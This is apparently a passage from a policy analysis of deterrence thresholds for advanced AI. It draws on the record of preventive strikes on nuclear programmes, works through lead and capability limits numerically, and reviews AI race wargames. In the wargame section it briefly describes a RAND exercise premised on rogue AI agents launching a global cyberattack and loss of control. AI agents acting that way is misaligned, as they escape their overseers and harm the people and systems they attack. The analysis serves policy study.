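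Digging the uranium out could take weeks or months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. If Iran recovered it, about 170 of its better centrifuges could finish enriching enough for one bomb in a month or two. Before June 2025, inspectors could estimate the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. The attacks have stopped Iran's known enrichment for now, but they have also removed much of the attackers' ability to measure how close Iran is to a bomb.

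The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may temporarily halt a programme but drive an advanced one underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It is too early to tell whether this has happened in Iran. The attackers can argue that a country with ruined plants is further from a bomb than one with working plants that is a week away from a bomb.

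### Which programmes states attack

Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have looked for patterns across the whole record. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues (2020) later reproduced the paper's estimate for past violent conflict from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the paper's explanation is correct.

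The result on retaliation seems to conflict with American restraint over China, and with Fuhrmann's own account of why Washington did not bomb North Korea in 1994. This may be partly because the data group serious plans with actual attacks. Fear of retaliation could have little effect on whether a government draws up a plan but a large effect on whether it carries the plan out. The record of abandoned plans is also incomplete, because historians know most about governments that have opened their archives.

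Sobek, Foster and Robison studied nuclear weapons programmes and military conflict across many countries. They found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to a bomb, then drops sharply once it has one. A state that is close to a bomb therefore has a strong reason to finish quickly, and a capability threshold would give an AI project the same reason to rush. Attackers tend to wait until the danger is close, although Israel's two raids suggest that strikes are easier early on.

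In *Unfair fights*, Robert Schub (2017) studied cases of rivals pursuing nuclear weapons and found that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a weak but rising one. Rivals approaching equality were not especially prone to it. One reason is that when the attacker starts out much stronger, a smaller shift in power is enough to make bargaining fail.

The two-period example gives the same result. If fighting does no damage to either side and B has a 60% chance of winning today, B attacks only if that chance will fall by more than 40 percentage points. At 90%, a fall of just over 10 points is enough, because B already expects to win almost everything and A has little more to concede. Schub's finding is mildly reassuring about the United States and China, which are much closer to equal than Israel and Iraq were, but less so about a country that gets far ahead in AI and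 then sees a weaker one catching up.

### Absolute lines, selectively applied

| Deciding state and target | Trigger considered | What the deciding state did |
|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1950 | The end of the American monopoly | Held back |
| United States and China, 1963–1964 | A first nuclear test | Held back |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A reactor about to start | Destroyed it |
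| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A reactor under construction | Destroyed it |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, since 2025 | Enrichment close to weapons grade | Bombed the sites repeatedly |

In every row, the state considering an attack already had nuclear weapons. The targets had none, except the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949 while Americans were still debating preventive war. The other targets were also much weaker. In the last four rows, the trigger was a level of capability, but the would-be attackers never proposed to hold themselves or their allies to it. Most talk of absolute thresholds therefore served to preserve a relative advantage.

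There are exceptions to this pattern. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq's reactor at Osirak in 1980, and Iraq repeatedly struck Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, though the two countries were at war. In 1967, Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but did not carry out the plan. Such cases are the closest in the record to a follower attacking a leader.

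Countries that stopped short of building a bomb provide another test. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries had developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons by 2012, and only ten ever built them. Japan has enough separated plutonium for about a thousand bombs, yet nobody threatens to attack it over this. It is an American ally, it admits inspectors, and few governments think it wants a bomb. Israel likewise left Algeria's nuclear programme alone, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the two countries not having fought a major war.

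So states considered both the capability and who was about to acquire it. This can be reasonable, since a government has more to fear from a rival it expects to use a weapon than from one it expects to show restraint. But it is a poor basis for a rule meant to prevent loss of control of AI, which is just as dangerous in an ally's laboratory. If a government proposes an absolute line for AI, its rivals may well suspect that the line is aimed at them, as the Begin Doctrine was aimed at Israel's enemies.

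### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and attackers have hit civilian sites. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Bushehr was meant to produce electricity. But a country can run a power station on uranium enriched to less than 5%, so it loses little by giving up 60% uranium. An AI system able to automate research might also be a company's main product, so giving it up would be a much greater loss. Bombing the data centre that runs it could also cut off services to hospitals and businesses in other countries.

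The Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian programmes belonged to governments, which could decide to stop them. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, and officials may not know how close a company is to a threshold. Threatening the US government works only if the government can restrain those companies. But AI companies, unlike Saddam Hussein's programme, depend on investors, who might abandon a project that a foreign power had threatened to destroy.

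Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. The comparison works fairly well for hardware, since destroying chips slows a project much as destroying centrifuges does. It doesn't work for a trained model, because uranium takes years to enrich and can't be copied, while a model's owner can copy it to another site before an attack. If the IAEA has lost track of hundreds of kilograms of uranium, a foreign government has little hope of accounting for every copy of a file. Destroying one AI site would therefore probably cause less delay than the nuclear record suggests.

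Both the United States and China also have nuclear weapons. States have sometimes considered attacking the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did during its 1969 border conflict with China, but have rarely done so. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers without provoking a nuclear response, so such an attack need not end in catastrophe. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. China would take a different risk by bombing an American data centre in peacetime, and no case in the nuclear record closely resembles that.

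## Combining the thresholds and testing the result

Governments that considered attacking nuclear programmes usually looked at how close the programme was to a bomb and who was running it. A state worried about AI can likewise look at both capability and the size of the lead. Some ways of combining the two would lead to more attacks than either threshold alone, and others to fewer.

### Four combined thresholds

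Suppose B, the deterring state, sets its capability threshold at the point where AI systems do 90% of a project's research, enough to speed up the work about tenfold. It also sets a 12-month limit on A's lead.

B could act only if A crosses both the lead threshold and the capability threshold. This avoids a war over a long lead in harmless systems, so it suits a state that fears only domination. It does almost nothing about loss of control, because A can run a recursion freely as long as B is close behind. The rule also restricts B very little, since B can cross the capability threshold while it is behind without breaking its own rule.

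B could instead act if A crosses either line. This covers both dangers, but B would attack more often than under any other rule, and A would have trouble staying safe. Even if A keeps its systems harmless, B may attack because A is too far ahead. If A shares its models to shorten the lead, it may push B towards the capability line. If the rule applied equally to both states, B would also have to stay below the capability line and, if it ever took the lead, keep that lead under 12 months. B would be reluctant to accept this. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state that wants to stay competitive while policing its rivals needs AI that strongly favours itself.

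A more gradual rule would shrink the permitted lead as capability rises. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of A's research, so the research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. The table shows two ways B could shrink a permitted lead that starts at 24 months.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research | Limit of 24(1 − *f*) months | Limit of 24(1 − *f*)² months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 24 | 24 |
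| 26% | 1.35 | 18 | 13 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4 | about a week |

The limit in the third column falls exactly as fast as research speeds up, so it always permits two years' worth of research at the old pace. It is still a lead threshold, but in more stable units. If B also wants to account for the danger of the systems themselves, the limit has to fall faster, as in the last column.

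Either limit becomes too small to measure when it matters most. If B's estimate of A's lead is typically off by three months, B has about a 21% chance of wrongly finding A over a 2.4-month limit when the two are level. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching for a critical moment that it cannot identify. A shrinking limit would make that worse. It would not restrict B's projects while B is behind, but if B took the lead, B would have to slow down or share more as its systems improved.

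The last option is to respond in two stages. If A crosses the capability line, B demands inspections and talks. B resorts to sabotage only if A is also more than 12 months ahead. A mistake at the first stage would cause a diplomatic quarrel rather than a war, so B could use a cruder line.

That helps with a problem raised in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers, who disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea. A line such as a benchmark score is easy to check, but the more exact it is, the less closely it matches the danger it is supposed to represent. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but very hard to measure. One researcher at a leading AI company expected that a fixed line chosen now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening. Five of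 the researchers clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid lines. A badly chosen line does much less harm if crossing it leads to inspections rather than missile strikes.

The two-stage approach runs into difficulty if A refuses the inspectors. If B responds with sabotage, it is applying a capability threshold with a delay. If B does nothing, A can keep working at ten times the old pace, gaining nine months' worth of old-pace research on B during every month of argument. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis considers a state that threatens targets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival admits inspectors. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. B would probably do better with measures stronger than talks but short of sabotage, such as trade restrictions, which it could lift as soon as the inspectors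 arrived.

B would also have to open its own projects to inspection at the same threshold. This is a lighter burden than stopping work, but it applies even while B is behind. Accepting it might make B's threats less dangerous to carry out. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that China would have a better chance of negotiating a slowdown on both sides if it limited its own projects.

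### Requiring two alarms

In the earlier example, B reviewed 1,000 cases, 50 of them dangerous, and only 32% of its indicator's alarms were correct. Suppose B adds a second, equally accurate indicator whose errors are independent of the first's.

| When B treats a case as an alarm | Alarms | Share that are true | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 140 | 32% | 10% |
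| Both of two indicators fire | 50 | 81% | 19% |
| Either of two indicators fires | 230 | 22% | 1% |

If both indicators have to fire, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless project falls from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), while the chance of catching a dangerous one falls only from 90% to 81%. Attacking is then justified at a lower level of risk. When a single indicator fires, a free attack is worthwhile only if a project over the line carries about a 78% risk of disaster. When both fire, a 31% risk is enough.

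Real indicators are rarely independent. Satellite images of a data centre and records of its electricity use both depend on how many chips are running, and both will mislead B if A is using the chips for an ordinary cloud business. Two spy agencies may rely on the same informant. A may also try to deceive B through both indicators at once. Suppose the second indicator repeats the first half the time and is independent the rest of the time. The share of alarms that are true then falls from 81% to 45%, and a project over the line would need to carry a 56% risk of disaster to justify a free attack.

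*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports milestones that researchers proposed, including the length of the tasks an AI system can finish alone, a system that trains another model without help, and a tenfold increase in researchers' output. General improvements in models tend to advance progress towards all three, so together they provide less evidence than three independent warnings would. Two researchers suggested watching for companies that keep their best models for their own research. This is a different kind of evidence and therefore a better second indicator, although a company might also hold a model back for safety testing.

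Requiring A to cross both a capability line and a lead limit is a weaker safeguard than using two independent tests, because B relies on the same estimate of A's progress for both. In the earlier example, A led by eight months, and B had about a 9% chance of wrongly concluding that A's lead exceeded the 12-month limit, even if B knew its own position exactly. If A is also four months short of the capability line, any overestimate of more than four months makes A appear to be over both thresholds, so the chance of a false alarm stays at about 9%. Two independent tests with that error rate would both be wrong less than 1% of the time.

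### Six rules in five situations

The table compares the four combined thresholds with the two simple ones. It uses the 90% capability line, the 12-month limit and the gentler version of the shrinking limit, and it assumes that every state applies its rule to itself.

In the first situation, A is 18 months ahead, but AI does only a tenth of its research. In the second, A and B have both just crossed the capability line, and A is a month ahead. In the third, A alone had a model over the line and led by 18 months, until B stole the model. In the fourth, an American company crosses the line without its government's backing, six months ahead of any foreign project. In the fifth, B is over the line and three months ahead of A.

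| Rule | Large lead in weak systems | Near-equals cross together | Laggard steals the model | Private firm crosses | Deterring state is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead threshold** | Stop A | No action | No action | No action | No action |
| **Capability threshold** | No action | Stop both | Stop both | Stop the firm | B stops itself |
| **Both lines crossed** | No action | No action | No action | No action | No action |
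| **Either line crossed** | Stop A | Stop both | Stop both | Stop the firm | B stops itself |
| **Shrinking lead** | No action | No action yet | No action | Stop the firm | B slows down or shares |
| **Two stages** | No action | Inspect both | Inspect both | Inspect the firm | B admits inspectors |

A large lead in weak systems triggers an attack under the lead threshold and under the rule that acts when either threshold is crossed. The shrinking limit avoids this because it still permits a lead of almost 22 months when AI does a tenth of the research.

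When two nearly equal rivals cross the capability threshold together, the shrinking limit on the lead only delays the attack. The limit falls to one month once AI does about 96% of the research, and a one-month lead then becomes too long. B would therefore attack late, when the recursion is almost complete. It would also attack only A, even though B's own project was nearly identical and just as likely to go wrong.

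Theft changes the results more than anything else. Before it, every rule called for force against A. Theft closes the gap in models, so the lead threshold, the shrinking limit and the rule that requires both lines no longer call for any response. The two-stage rule now calls only for inspections, while the capability threshold calls for stopping two projects. A state that fears only domination may therefore prefer stealing a model to bombing a data centre, as long as it has enough chips to use the model. Theft could still start a conflict, especially if A blames the wrong country. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists difficult attribution as one of MAIM's weaknesses compared with nuclear deterrence.

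B ought to respond differently to a private firm that lacks government backing, even though this does not change what the firm's system can do. If B bombs the company's data centre, it attacks American territory, and Washington will have to defend a project it may not have wanted. Demanding an inspection instead would give Washington a chance to stop the company itself. But B may not believe that the company acted alone. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would make it even harder to persuade Beijing that a company was acting alone.

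When the deterring state, B, is itself over the capability threshold, the lead threshold gives it no reason to stop, because its three-month lead is well within the limit. The capability threshold requires B to shut down its own most valuable project. A government is more likely to ignore this result than any other, and if B does, its next threat against A will resemble the selective enforcement of the nuclear cases. The two-stage rule is easier to obey because B can admit inspectors and keep working, but anyone who thinks a recursion is too dangerous to run even under inspection will object to the rule for that reason.

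The rule that requires both thresholds to be crossed triggers no action in any of the five situations. It has some use, because it would have triggered action before the theft, when A had both a dangerous model and a long lead. But a government that chose it as a cautious compromise should understand how many situations it would leave unaddressed.

### What players do in exercises

The closest thing to a trial of these rules is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which small teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. The teams compete to develop "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that the lead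 facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

In many games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, which is the behaviour a lead threshold would formalise. But several teams often finished together on the last turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough for the story to end badly. Parity in these games created more chances of disaster, but only because the designers made every team roll separately.

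In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team the choice of delaying its system for safety. No team ever took it, even though many players already worried about AI safety in real life. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or work together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. A capability threshold that relies on the deterring state to stop its own project would have failed with these players.

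Theft was also among the most common events, so the third situation in the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. Because one side often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, a late theft could transform the race in a single turn.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues include the game's facilitators, who were summarising their own impressions, and the team had written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited players largely by word of mouth, from circles already interested in AI risk. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge, though not necessarily experience of governing. The game also ends soon after the most advanced AI arrives, so players who attack on the last turn don't face the consequences of the war they start.

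Abecassis reports on other tabletop exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In these games, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls his sample limited. In Intelligence Rising, disruptions to the chip supply also slowed progress without stopping it, and they made the world less stable.

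Mutual sabotage is a particular problem for a lead threshold. If A and B each set the other back six months, the lead doesn't change and B has taken the risk for nothing. Under a capability threshold, the same exchange at least delays both sides from crossing the threshold by six months, which is useful if the two governments spend the time on safety research or a treaty.

RAND's exercises focus on how officials make decisions. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, participants advise the American president. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

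Neither report established that anyone had crossed a threshold, and participants had to judge for themselves whether the technical claims were true. Their advice depended on which danger they took more seriously. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. A president who announced a threshold without saying which danger it addressed would presumably get both kinds of advice.

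The American company's request is a version of the private-firm situation. Participants often favoured investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations for them, and some suggested giving them access to classified data. Each of these measures would make it harder for the US government to tell China's government that the company was acting alone.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND exercise, this one about loss of control. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. By then a capability threshold can no longer prevent the disaster, so the exercise is more about recovery than prevention.

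Both scenarios belong to a series of two-hour exercises. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry spent more than 1,400 hours in total playing them. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, which is fair because two hours of discussion cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. In Two Moonshots, every player was advising Washington, so the results offer little evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American threat.

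Some evidence also suggests that players in crisis games pay less attention to a rival's AI than a threshold would require. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from early 2023 in which the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on experienced players' strategies. AI was much weaker then, and military leaders may well take it more seriously now. Still, a government shouldn't assume that its officials will respond to a threshold just because it is written down.

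### Signs that a threshold is failing

A deterring state might not find out in time that its threshold has stopped working, because a rival has no reason to announce that it no longer believes the threat. Officials and outside observers can look for four signs that this has happened.

- The state redraws its line after each crossing. Because progress is gradual, B may be tempted to move the line each time A reaches it, and A then learns that crossing it costs nothing. Some revision is legitimate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to make any system of deterrence temporary. But B should explain the change before anyone reaches the old line, and the new one should also bind B.

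- Officials cannot say what would satisfy them. It is worth asking whether B would withdraw its threat if A helped it catch up, and whether it would do so if A stopped below the capability line while still ahead. If officials reject both, their real objection is probably to A.

- The deterring state exempts itself. This can happen without an announcement, for instance if B classifies its own project as defensive or never asks its companies how much of their research AI is doing. A useful test is whether anyone in B's government has the authority to halt a domestic project at the line, and whether the companies know who that is.

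- Rivals hide work that they used to publish. Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons too, so what they hide matters more than how much. If work close to the capability line disappears, A may be getting ready to cross it unseen. If A also stops publishing harmless work in which it happens to lead, it has probably concluded that B will attack over the lead, whatever B says about dangerous capabilities.
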